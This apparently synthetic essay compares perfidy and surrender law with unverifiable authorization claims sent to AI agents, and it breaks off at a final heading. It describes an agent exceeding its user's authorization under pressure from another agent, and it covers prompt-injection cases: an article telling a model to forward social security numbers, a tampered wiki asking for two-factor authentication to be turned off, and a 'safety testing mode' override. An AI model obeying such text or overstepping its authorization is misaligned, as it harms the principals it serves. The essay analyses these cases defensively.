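# Honoring signals that can be faked, from surrender flags to authorization claims

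## Surrender flags, perfidy and claims an agent cannot check

A protective signal is a sign, such as a white flag or a red cross, that one party uses to ask another to refrain from harm. These signals are easy to fake, since anyone with a white sheet can make a white flag. They work only while receivers usually honor them and senders rarely abuse them, so the law of war has long treated some abuses as crimes. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or access controls, now receive messages with the same weakness. For example, someone writes that a manager approved a request, or that she needs risky information for her job, and the agent cannot check whether the claim is true.

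When a soldier raises a white flag from a trench as the enemy advances, their nearest rifleman can see the flag, the soldier's hands and perhaps his weapon. The rifleman cannot see whether the soldier means to surrender, or whether the others in the trench have agreed to stop shooting. He may be dead in seconds if he holds his fire and the flag is a trick, but if he shoots and the surrender is real, he has killed someone who had quit the fight.

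Someone messages an agent that manages access to company software, writing that a contractor's read access to a dashboard "is authorized" and asking the agent to set it up. The agent can see which account sent the message and may find the contractor in the staff directory. But the sender doesn't say who gave permission, and the agent can't tell from the information it has whether the dashboard's owner ever agreed. The agent could ask the owner, but that would cause a delay. Read access is easy to withdraw later, but the contractor will still know what he has read.

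A user may tell a chatbot that she is a locksmith and ask how to open a certain lock. The AI model receives only her text, so it cannot check her licence or see her van or the door. If she is lying, the answer may help a burglar. If she is honest and the model refuses, a customer stays locked out, and the locksmith learns that telling the truth about her trade doesn't help.

A receiver can err by honoring an untrue claim (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a true one (a false refusal). For a soldier, either error can get someone killed. In an office or a chat, the errors usually do less harm but differ more in how much they do, which is one reason people disagree about how far the soldier's case should guide the others.

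### What the law prohibits

The central rule on false protective signals is Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Article 37 bars killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary's confidence about protection under the law of armed conflict while intending to betray that confidence.

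The adversary may believe that he owes protection or that he is entitled to it. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023) gives an example of each. In one, a soldier spares a military target because he thinks it is civilian. In the other, a soldier surrenders to an enemy who accepts the surrender and then betrays it, so the side receiving a surrender can also commit perfidy.

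Article 37 lists four examples:

- feigning a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender
- feigning incapacity from wounds or sickness
- feigning civilian status
- feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict

In its online casebook the ICRC adds improper use of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal.

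The same article expressly permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An inflatable tank deceives the enemy about where the armor is, but it does not exploit a rule that obliges him to hold his fire. Onishi borrows the jurist Robert Kolb's distinction that perfidy deceives an adversary about the law, while a ruse deceives him about a fact.

Enemy uniforms show how the formula works. Before the Battle of the Bulge in 1944, Otto Skorzeny's German commandos put on American uniforms to slip through the lines. An American who let one of them through mistook him for a friend, which is an error of fact and involves no rule of protection. Jackson recounts in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* that the court acquitted Skorzeny and his men because prosecutors produced no evidence that they had killed or wounded Americans while fighting in those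 uniforms. Article 39 of the Protocol now forbids wearing enemy uniforms during attacks, as an offence separate from perfidy.

Other cases are less clear, such as Onishi's example of a bomb in the spare tire of a parked car. Whether this is perfidy depends on whether the victim walked past because the law protects civilian cars or because he noticed no threat. Onishi favors the second reading, which makes the bomb a ruse, but finds the answer less clear if the car is driving toward the victim. States have also tended to tolerate disguising military objects as civilian ones, even though the treaty lists posing as a civilian person as an example of perfidy. Zagaris (2026), in *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, discusses a US military aircraft, painted to look civilian, that the Defense Department used in a strike that killed eleven people on a boat in September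 2025.

### Why the ban stops at killing, injuring and capturing

Many false claims to protection fall outside Article 37. According to Onishi, the ICRC wanted a broader definition of perfidy that included betrayals of moral as well as legal obligation, but several states found it too vague. The US Army course text *Treachery and Perfidy* records that the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban either. One reason for the limit was that the drafters did not want to condemn a soldier who saves his own life by playing dead.

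*Perfidy and ruses of war*, in the *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, explains that Article 37's ban on perfidy does not cover damage to property, so a saboteur who dresses as a civilian to blow up an empty depot does not breach it. On the usual reading, a soldier who feigns surrender, opens fire and misses does not breach it either. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, finds it illogical to tolerate an attempt merely because it failed, and would make attempts punishable. He argues that each time a fighter poses as a civilian in order to kill, soldiers on the other side become a little less ready to trust that people who look like civilians are civilians, whether or not anyone was hit.

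Corn also quotes an example from Matthew Greer, who had proposed a wider definition of perfidy. Soldiers who wave a flag of truce to cover their own escape probably don't commit perfidy, but they make the enemy less likely to stop shooting the next time it sees one. The example somewhat overstates the gap in the law, because Article 38 of the Protocol separately forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce, regardless of the result. A man who feigns a wound and then crawls away is a better example, and the drafters meant to exempt him.

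Criminal liability is narrower still. The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to kill or wound members of the hostile nation or army "treacherously", but does not extend the crime to capture. A commentary in the Case Matrix Network's collection takes its examples of treachery largely from Article 37, provided that death or wounding results. The Statute has a parallel crime for civil wars, which covers treacherously killing or wounding a "combatant adversary". A second commentary in the same collection interprets that phrase to include anyone who takes part in the fighting for the other side. Outside the Statute, the United States holds that customary law does not forbid capture by perfidy, while the ICRC holds that it does.

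The Protocol requires states to prosecute or extradite people who commit what it calls "grave breaches". According to Jackson, perfidy counts as one only when someone misuses an internationally protected emblem and causes death or serious injury. Corn adds that prosecutors rarely bring perfidy charges. So although the law of war punishes false surrender, a soldier tempted to fake one has little reason to fear a trial. Discipline on his own side and the thought that he may one day need the signal himself are more likely to restrain him.

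### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol also binds the receiver of the signal, forbidding attacks on anyone the attacker recognizes, or should recognize, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). That includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Killing such a person is a war crime under the Rome Statute.

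The treaties leave the practical details open. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, works through military manuals and other state practice and proposes three conditions:

1. The person performs a positive act which clearly indicates that he no longer intends to take part in the fighting.
2. The opposing force can reasonably be expected, in the circumstances, to notice the offer.
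3. The person submits unconditionally to the captor's authority.

The first condition puts the burden on the sender. Many states' manuals agree that laying down weapons and raising one's hands meets it, but retreating does not, since retreating troops can regroup and counterattack. States disagree about the white flag. Manuals from Cameroon, Belgium, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States takes it to express only a wish to negotiate, while Canada and Côte d'Ivoire teach that it does not necessarily mean surrender. According to the British manual, the flag legally only opens communication, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during an action. A signal can therefore fail without any deception, because the two sides have learned different meanings. Buchan concludes that waving a white flag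 is not a legally recognized way to surrender and urges states to settle the matter. A soldier who waves one would be safer if he also dropped his rifle and put his hands up.

The law's second condition takes account of what a receiver can perceive. A soldier fighting at speed and at night may miss an honest offer of surrender without breaking the law. A commander who has his enemy pinned down and has good binoculars may have to use them, if doing so does not compromise his mission.

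The third condition makes surrender bearable for the receiver. In Buchan's account, a person who shows an intent to surrender creates a rebuttable presumption that he is no longer a threat. He must then keep confirming it by obeying reasonable orders to kneel, stand still or put his hands behind his back, or lose his protection. During the Falklands war of 1982, the director of the British army's legal services advised that troops still under fire from other enemy soldiers could stay where they were and order the surrendering men to come forward, as long as this did not put those men in the crossfire. The rifleman cannot verify the flag when it goes up, but he can make the surrendering man take on much of the risk in the minute that follows.

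### Why protect a signal that anyone can fake

Buchan gives the standard rationale for protecting fighters who surrender. Fighters would have no incentive to surrender if the law didn't guarantee their safety once they had laid down their weapons, and "fights to the death would invariably ensue". Killing people who have stopped fighting also serves no military purpose, because they no longer pose a threat. In its commentary on the Protocol, which Buchan cites, the ICRC ranks this protection among the treaty's most important rules.

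Most writers on international law did not accept a general customary rule against killing those who surrender unconditionally until about 1900. Roman commanders recognized no duty to accept a surrender. Medieval chivalry obliged a Christian knight to spare another Christian knight who yielded, but it did not protect common soldiers or non-Christians.

Safe surrender also requires that it be reasonable for the other side to accept it, which the ban on perfidy is meant to ensure. Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, treats the law of war as a kind of currency that enemies can exchange, backed by a basic trust between them. He holds that even one act of perfidy can permanently compromise that exchange, a strong empirical claim that needs support from the record of actual surrenders. Onishi reports a more measured version from Ireland's delegation at the conference that drafted the Protocol. The delegation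 argued that many of the rules depend on combatants' willingness to apply them, which in turn depends on each side's trust in the other's honesty. The Lieber Code, which President Lincoln issued to Union forces in 1863, went further. Under its Article 117, deceiving the enemy with flags of protection could be good cause for him to stop respecting such flags.

Honoring a surrender is thus a convention, a shared practice that each party has reason to follow because the others follow it. A false surrender kills or endangers the soldiers who believed it, and it also makes soldiers less likely to honor the next surrender, even a sincere one. Article 37 deals mainly with the harm to the deceived soldiers, while its critics are mostly concerned with the harm to people who surrender later.

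### Identity, evidence and permission

An AI agent acts on behalf of principals, the people or organizations whose instructions it should weigh. In the office, these might be the company that deployed the agent and the employee who gave it a task. Much of what an agent reads comes from other sources, such as outside email, web pages and other companies' agents. The message about the dashboard contains an authorization claim, a statement that someone has permission for an action. The locksmith makes a claim of benign intent, a statement about who she is or why she is asking, meant to show that helping her is harmless.

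Swindlers have long used both kinds of claim on people. Social engineering means getting access or help by deceiving whoever controls it instead of breaking the technology. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents as targets. The sender, which may be a person, a script or another agent, deliberately uses misleading communication to exploit how the target responds to cues of credibility, authority or obligation, so that the target departs from what its user authorized.

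Boots gives an example in which almost everything the deceiver relies on can be true. An organization asks its agent to draft a brief about an event. An agent from another service offers to help check the facts, and the first agent agrees. Later the helper claims to be in charge of verification, reports that the facts are in order and presses for the brief to go out at once, arguing that the two had agreed to work together. But the organization had approved only a draft.

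That request raises three issues, which Boots treats separately. Authentication means establishing who a sender is by evidence other than the sender's word. Support means that the evidence bears out what the sender claims, for instance that someone has checked the brief. Authorization means establishing what a sender may do or request. Even if the helper were the service it says it is and every fact in the brief were correct, publishing would still exceed the permission. This is closely related to the confused deputy problem in computer science, in which an outsider induces an intermediary to misuse authority it holds on someone else's behalf.

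An experiment by Boots suggests that an agent can judge the evidence correctly and still exceed its authorization. In two fictional briefing tasks, a sender asked for a step beyond what the user had allowed. When the sender also cited a limited earlier agreement as a reason to comply, the receiving agent's rate of unauthorized requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The evidence still supported the agent's decisions, so better fact-checking would not have prevented this failure. The model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents.

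In the dashboard case, authentication alone settles little. The message may come from a colleague's real account, but that colleague may have no authority over the dashboard, or may honestly believe that somebody else approved the access. A credential, meaning evidence of identity or permission that is hard to forge, would settle the question. An example is a signed token from the dashboard's owner that names the contractor and the access. A credential would help less in the locksmith case, because a licence shows that someone is a locksmith but not that the lock belongs to a customer, and often there is no owner or manager the model could ask. It would hardly help the soldier at all, because he already knows that he faces an enemy and needs to know that enemy's intention, which no document can certify.

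Surrender also differs from an authorization claim in a way that makes the law of war harder to apply here. A soldier who surrenders asks the enemy not to attack him, then hands over his weapon and puts himself in the enemy's power. Whoever wrote the dashboard message asks the agent to do something and gives up nothing in return. If the locksmith is a fraud, she can close the window and try again with another story.

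There are four main positions on such claims. The strictest is that an unchecked claim carries no authority, so the agent should act only on permissions it can confirm. The second is that the agent should presume good faith. Article 50 of the Protocol lends this some support, since it treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The third is that the response should depend on what the claim would unlock, so an agent would treat a claim made to get help with a lock differently from one made to get help with a nerve agent. The fourth is to make the signals themselves checkable, as with proposed digital versions of the red cross emblem, and to punish forgery. All four accept that some senders lie and most do not. It remains unresolved how much a stranger's word should change what an agent does when it has to answer before anyone can check, and who should bear the loss if that word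 turns out to be false.

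## The case for giving unchecked claims no authority

A security engineer would say that a stranger's word should change nothing. Anyone can type "my manager approved this", so the sentence is no evidence that a manager approved anything. Permission must come from outside the conversation, perhaps from a record of who owns the dashboard, or from the owner through a channel the stranger cannot write to. Without that permission, the agent should not act, however plausible the message sounds.

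This argument holds even if most people are honest. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot how to open a certain lock, and ten of them are burglars. Half of the honest people mention a trade or some other good reason, and the other half just ask. Once the burglars learn that a good reason gets a better answer, all ten will give one. The people who give reasons then include 495 honest people and ten burglars. About 2% of them are burglars, compared with 1% of everyone who asked, so a good reason is now slight evidence that the person is a burglar. If all the honest people learn to give reasons too, the share falls back to 1%, and a reason no longer helps the chatbot tell burglars from honest people.

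A claim counts in the speaker's favor only if honest people make it more often than liars do, and liars have a strong incentive to make whichever claim works. This condition follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds that a speaker is honest after making a claim equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the rate at which honest people make the claim and divided by the rate at which dishonest people make it. In the example, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1.

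A swindler who deceives a bank clerk has fooled only that clerk, but someone who finds a false claim that works on an AI model can try it on every copy of that model until the developer notices.

The engineer would rather not depend on the model's judgment at all. A practitioner's guide by alokrm (2026), *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, describes a support assistant that has to summarize a customer's ticket, and the ticket tells it to send an email. The guide advises assuming that the model may obey and making sure that the email fails anyway. The application around the model keeps its own record of which employee asked for the summary, which ticket the assistant may read and where the summary may go. Since that record does not include email, the assistant can't send one even if the ticket's writer convinces the model completely.

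### The compiler and the billing file

The standard example among engineers is older than AI agents and involves no lie. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy described an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story, which he calls nearly true, concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

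1. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the language people used, in a file in its own directory. To make this possible, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler the right to write to files in that directory.
3. The company's billing file was in the same directory.
4. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
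5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, found that it did, and let it write over the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file and never claimed to have one. He typed the file's name and stole no password. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, and the analysis does not depend on his intent.

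The compiler had some rights from the user who ran it and others from Tymshare, and it had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy traces the accident to this and therefore calls the compiler a confused deputy. Computer scientists call such rights ambient authority because they apply to whatever the program does, no matter who asked for it.

The obvious repairs all failed. The compiler could not reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject files in its own directory either, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have had to change the compiler for each new one. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each change either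 opened holes in programs that had been secure or broke legitimate programs. The engineers then let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but some applications needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for a file he can already write to, instead of the file's name, and the compiler uses that capability to write his debugging output. It writes the statistics using a separate capability from Tymshare. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot hand one over, so the compiler never has to judge his request. An everyday example of a capability, from UT Austin lecture slides on the case, is the file descriptor, a handle for a file that a program has already opened.

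Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable ones that relied on lists of who may use what. His employer had developed a capability system, so he had a stake in the comparison, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on that product.

### An agent with rights of its own

The agent that manages access to company software is in much the same position as the compiler. Its job lets it add people to many dashboards. Suppose a colleague with no rights over one of those dashboards writes that a contractor's access "is authorized". If the agent believes her and goes ahead, the dashboard software checks only whether the agent may add users, then lets the contractor in. No one has checked whether the colleague was allowed to add the contractor herself.

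Under Hardy's remedy, the agent would use the requester's rights instead of its own. It could add the contractor for her only if she could do so herself, whatever she wrote. alokrm recommends the same for the support assistant, which should open a ticket with the rights of the employee who asked rather than the broader rights of an account that all employees share.

An agent is easier to misuse than the compiler in one way. Tymshare's user could influence which file the compiler used only by typing a name in the place provided for one. An agent reads email, web pages and documents, and a stranger can put a request or a false permission into any of them. Blocking suspicious phrases is like checking for the billing file's name, because there will always be another phrase to block.

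People who hold this view usually also favor least privilege, which means giving each program only the rights its task requires. For example, a swindler cannot trick a support assistant into sending email if the assistant has no ability to send it. This limits the damage a false claim can do, but an agent that manages access must be able to grant it, so it can still be tricked into granting it to the wrong person.

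Zero trust is a reaction to company networks that treated anyone already inside as safe. A zero-trust system checks identity and permission for each request, wherever it comes from. The colleague's message therefore gains no authority from arriving in the company's internal chat. The name is a little misleading, because an employee with the right credentials can still get in, from a café as easily as from her desk.

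### How OpenAI ranks instructions

These measures work outside the model. OpenAI applies a related idea to the model's own behavior in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorted everything a model reads into six levels of authority:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation |
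| System | Further rules from OpenAI, which can vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Instructions from the person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, untrusted text or images in anyone's message |

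A message's level of authority depends on the channel it came through. The application labels each message with its source, so an email whose writer calls it a system message is still an email. Even a high level of authority doesn't make every claim effective. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still follow the root rules.

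The model should ignore instructions in the bottom group unless someone with authority has delegated some to them. It can still use the text as information. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The model should write the summary, point out the odd instruction and ask whether the user wants it carried out.

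Delegation is harder to handle. In another example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on the company's wiki, but an attacker has changed the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The user did delegate authority to the page, so its source alone gives the model no reason to stop. OpenAI wants the model to notice that no IT department would normally ask for this, and to check with the user. An attacker who added only one plausible account to an otherwise normal list might well go unnoticed.

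OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganizing it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), so the rule on tool output and quoted text presumably still stands. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the same order of control, with OpenAI first, then developers, then users.

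Some of the changes do affect unchecked claims. OpenAI now treats manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk, and it added a note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. It also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. The 2025 version listed expanding permissions to systems or data, the action requested in the dashboard message, as one such side effect. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

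KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new example in the Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically. When the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent asks its user before paying, rather than accepting the new details or rejecting the bill. Anyone can write new bank details on an invoice, but a real supplier may also have changed banks.

This ranking applies to instructions, but many of the claims at issue are statements of fact. The locksmith names her trade in a user message, which lets her direct the model's work within the limits that OpenAI and the developer have set. That authority doesn't establish that she is a locksmith. The ranking leaves open how far the model should believe her, and OpenAI separately asks its models to presume good intent.

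### Giving a claim no weight is not refusing

A receiver gives a claim no weight if it would respond the same way without the claim. To apply this rule, an agent can imagine the message with the claim deleted and decide how it would respond. Sometimes it would refuse, but often it would help, either immediately or after checking something.

With the words "is authorized" removed, the dashboard message is a colleague's request to give a contractor read access. If company policy lets any employee arrange that, the agent should grant the access. If only the dashboard's owner can decide, the agent should pass the request to the owner and tell the colleague it has done so. Neither response depends on whether her claim is true. An agent that refused her request because she offered no proof would also break the rule, because it would treat her worse than if she had made no claim.

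A claim can still be useful as a lead. If the colleague had written that Priya in finance approved the access, the agent could ask her, which may be quicker than finding out who owns the dashboard. The agent would have to know from its own records that Priya has the right to approve it, and the permission would come from her reply.

Suppose a locksmith asks a model how to open a certain lock, and the model gives no weight to her claim about her trade. If the lock is common and the method is in any hobbyist's handbook, the developer may be happy for the model to explain it to anyone, including her. If the method defeats a lock that protects pharmacies, the developer may want the model to explain it to no one, and the locksmith gets no answer even though she told the truth.

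The rule makes sense only for claims that would gain the speaker something. If she had written that she wanted to get into a neighbor's flat while he was away, it would be absurd for the model to ignore that. People seldom invent an admission that will get them turned down, so this kind of statement is believable without proof. Similarly, a bank can block a card on a caller's word but ask for proof before unblocking one.

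How much harm is done by giving unchecked claims no authority depends on what happens when there is no claim. A rifleman who gave a white flag no weight would keep shooting, as he was doing before it went up, and the law forbids that if the surrender is clear. In the office, if the colleague made the request without the claim, the person receiving it would ask the dashboard's owner, perhaps causing a day's delay, which a company can usually tolerate.

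### One answer for everyone

Critics of the rule point out that most honest context comes without a credential. A tenant who has lost her keys has no document that a chatbot could check, and neither does a novelist researching a burglary. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI itself notes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Much of what it can learn about that situation comes from what the user chooses to write. If none of that can count in the user's favor, the model has to give everyone who asks the same question the same answer, which will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

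In the example of the thousand people, a model that explains the lock helps ten burglars, and a model that declines fails 990 honest people. Under the rule, someone still has to choose between false acceptance and false refusal, but they choose once for each question instead of once for each person.

How much information a model loses by ignoring unchecked claims depends on how well those claims separate honest people from liars. In the example they don't, because every burglar has learned what to write. But where a false claim would gain little, few people will bother to make one, and honest people may well make the claim more often than liars do. A model that ignores the claim in those cases throws away information. We can't tell from the arithmetic how often this happens. We also can't tell from tests of how models respond to claims, because they measure the models and not the people who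 write to them.

One argument for giving unchecked claims no authority is that it makes responses predictable, since the same request gets the same answer whatever the person claims. OpenAI argues, in defense of written rules in general, that specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts and make a model's behavior easier to understand, and that reasoning applies here too. Another argument is that this rule treats liars and honest people the same. If a good story got a better answer, practiced liars would do best, and honest people who never thought to explain themselves would do worst.

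Another reply is to leave the checking to someone who can do it. A company that sells tools to locksmiths could verify their licences when they sign up, then tell the model in its developer instructions that its users are locksmiths. Users can't write to the channel that carries those instructions, and OpenAI can hold the company to its usage policies. Signed permissions could work similarly between companies. Such checks would help the locksmith but not the tenant, because nobody certifies that a person has lost their keys.

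An agent also cannot make up for every missing credential by asking its principal. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that if a model asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may start confirming everything out of habit. Their approval would then be worth little more than a stranger's claim, even though it came through the right channel. An agent that follows the strict rule therefore has to ask only about requests that matter.

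The replies are strongest when an agent would be using someone else's rights. The dashboard's owner can say yes or no, and an honest colleague loses only some time. The replies are weaker when the request is for information. The locksmith isn't asking the model to use anyone's rights over the door, so the model is not a deputy in Hardy's sense. Under the strict rule, she gets whatever answer the developer thought right for everyone who might ask about that lock.

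## The case for presuming good faith

A model could give the locksmith a better answer if it believed her. On this opposing view, a receiver should honor a signal unless there is evidence against it, and a sender who lied carries the blame.

People who presume good faith can accept the arithmetic of the thousand people. In that example, a good reason was no evidence of honesty, but none was needed because nearly everyone who asked was honest. A model that refuses all 505 people who gave a good reason fails 495 honest people to stop ten burglars, who may well learn the same thing from a locksmithing video.

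### What a soldier owes in doubt

A soldier may not refuse a valid offer of surrender, even when accepting it is awkward. Buchan discusses a case from Iraq that came to light in 2010, when WikiLeaks published US military logs. An American helicopter crew attacked a truck, then reported by radio that two insurgents had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. Buchan agrees with a commentator who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". A helicopter crew may have no way to take prisoners, but the rule only requires them not to attack people who are surrendering.

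An enemy must make his offer to surrender clear, so if it is unclear whether he is surrendering at all, the doubt counts against him. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US report on the incident argued that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes the risk that his opponent won't see the offer or can't halt the assault in time.

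Article 50 of the Protocol requires a soldier who doubts whether someone is a fighter to treat that person as a civilian. Under the same article, a civilian population remains civilian even if some fighters live among it, so a commander can't treat a whole village as hostile because a few of its people are.

States have limited this presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and its *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. In July 2023 the Defense Department revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they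 are military targets.

The locksmith is more like the stranger in Article 50 than the soldier surrendering from a trench. That soldier was trying to kill the rifleman a minute ago, whereas the model has no evidence against the locksmith. But the comparison with Article 50 is limited, because the article only requires a soldier to hold his fire, while the locksmith is asking the model for help.

Honoring a signal can also go badly when nobody has lied. At Goose Green, during the Falklands war, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant went forward with two men to accept what he took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. A US Army legal handbook that Buchan quotes calls the incident disputed but suggests that one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not. If the second group never saw the flag, there was no liar to blame, just as there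 is none when a colleague is honestly mistaken about an approval.

### Duties that depend on a convention

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a state at war must not commit acts that would make mutual trust impossible in a later peace. His examples include using assassins and poisoners, and breaking the terms of a surrender. He reasoned that enemies have to keep some trust in each other even while they fight, or they could never make peace and the war would become one of extermination. He counted this among the rules that states must obey immediately, whatever their circumstances.

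Kant's rule applies to captors as well as surrendering soldiers, and it forbids even a false surrender that hurts nobody. But the rule is about betrayal, and it doesn't settle how much a receiver must trust an ambiguous signal.

In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), the philosopher George Mavrodes gave a different account of why such duties bind. He asked why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers but not enemy civilians. The usual answer was that civilians are innocent, but Mavrodes pointed out that a civilian may eagerly support the war while a conscript opposes it. He suggested that the difference comes from a convention.

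Mavrodes asked readers to imagine that nations settled their wars by single combat between two champions. This would save nearly everyone else, if the losing side accepted the result. It probably wouldn't, but a rule that confines the killing to soldiers is a less ambitious version of the same idea, and armies do follow it to some extent. Once such a rule is in force, people have a serious moral duty to obey it because it makes the war less terrible. Mavrodes compared this to driving on the right. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it endangers people where everyone else keeps right.

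One's duty therefore depends partly on what other people actually do. If the enemy ignores the convention, a duty based only on that convention may lapse, although there may be other reasons to spare the same people. So an agent's developer who relies on Mavrodes has to show that agents and the people who type claims to them already share a convention, or could come to share one.

### Whether people may believe what they are told

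Another argument for presuming good faith does not depend on a special convention. Everyone relies on what other people tell them, usually without checking, and philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies this.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, testimony is like any other evidence and deserves as much belief as its past accuracy supports.

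Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would be weakest in children and grow as they learned, but children believe almost anything and become more cautious with age. He added that a person who waited for reasons before believing anyone could not believe even a thousandth of what people told him. Reid's point about children shows where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that adults are right to keep it or that machines should have it.

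In *Content Preservation*, Tyler Burge (1993) argued that a hearer is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if he understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. Burge reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that reason has the function of presenting truths. The hearer therefore doesn't need a record of the speaker's past honesty before believing her. Burge thought that lying works against this function even when it serves the liar's interests, so a hearer may treat it as an exception until something suggests otherwise.

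Elizabeth Fricker rejected this kind of presumption in *Against Gullibility* (1994), calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agreed that nobody can check all testimony from scratch. But she argued that a hearer can assess a particular speaker on a particular subject, and should keep watching for signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject. This may be so habitual that the hearer doesn't notice doing it. On Burge's view, the locksmith's reader may believe her if nothing seems wrong. Fricker would also require the reader to be paying attention and able to notice if something were wrong.

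A model can notice some signs of deceit, such as a supposed locksmith misusing the terms of her trade or mentioning a neighbor who is away until Sunday. But a burglar can have another chatbot write a flawless locksmith's message. Close reading can't catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text, so a model that believes such a message is relying on the fact that most people are honest.

The entitlement is also only a right to believe a claim, so it helps the locksmith, who wants information, more than the colleague, who wants access for a contractor. Even an agent that fully believes the colleague still needs the dashboard owner's approval if company policy requires it.

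### Answering a distress call

The system for rescue at sea presumes good faith. Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, a ship's master who learns "from any source" that people are in distress must go to them at full speed if able to help, so a radio call from a stranger is enough. A master who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary to go must record the reason in the ship's log. The treaty also forbids using a distress signal for any other purpose.

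Section 521 of title 14 of the US Code makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully send the Coast Guard a false distress message. The maximum sentence is six years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The statute also sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, and makes the sender liable for everything the Coast Guard spent on the search.

Courts can punish people who make false distress reports. In March 2012 Danik Kumar, a student pilot flying over Lake Erie, told air traffic control that he had seen a flare. He then reported a fishing boat with people in life jackets, and American and Canadian crews searched for a boat that did not exist. Kumar pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to three months in prison and ordered him to repay about $277,000 to the Coast Guard and $212,000 to the Canadian forces. A federal appeals court upheld the sentence in 2014.

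Deliberate hoaxes are a small part of the false signals that rescuers receive. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the American part of the satellite system that detects emergency beacons, has long reported that more than nine in ten beacon alerts are false alarms. Most happen because someone set off a beacon by accident or mishandled it. Rescuers can rule out many of them by telephoning the registered owner. So a signal can be worth answering even when it is usually false, as long as checking is easy and missing a real emergency would be terrible.

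The American penalty applies only to people who know their message is false. A frightened sailor who calls for help and turns out not to need it has committed no crime, so he has no reason to hesitate. A model that refuses everyone who claims to be a locksmith, by contrast, denies help to honest locksmiths because some burglars lie.

Distress calls don't prove that presuming good faith would work elsewhere, because coast guards have public money for wasted searches and a hoax doesn't normally give the hoaxer anything he can use against a third person. A burglar who gets a good answer about a lock, however, can use it to break in the same night.

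### What OpenAI tells its models to assume

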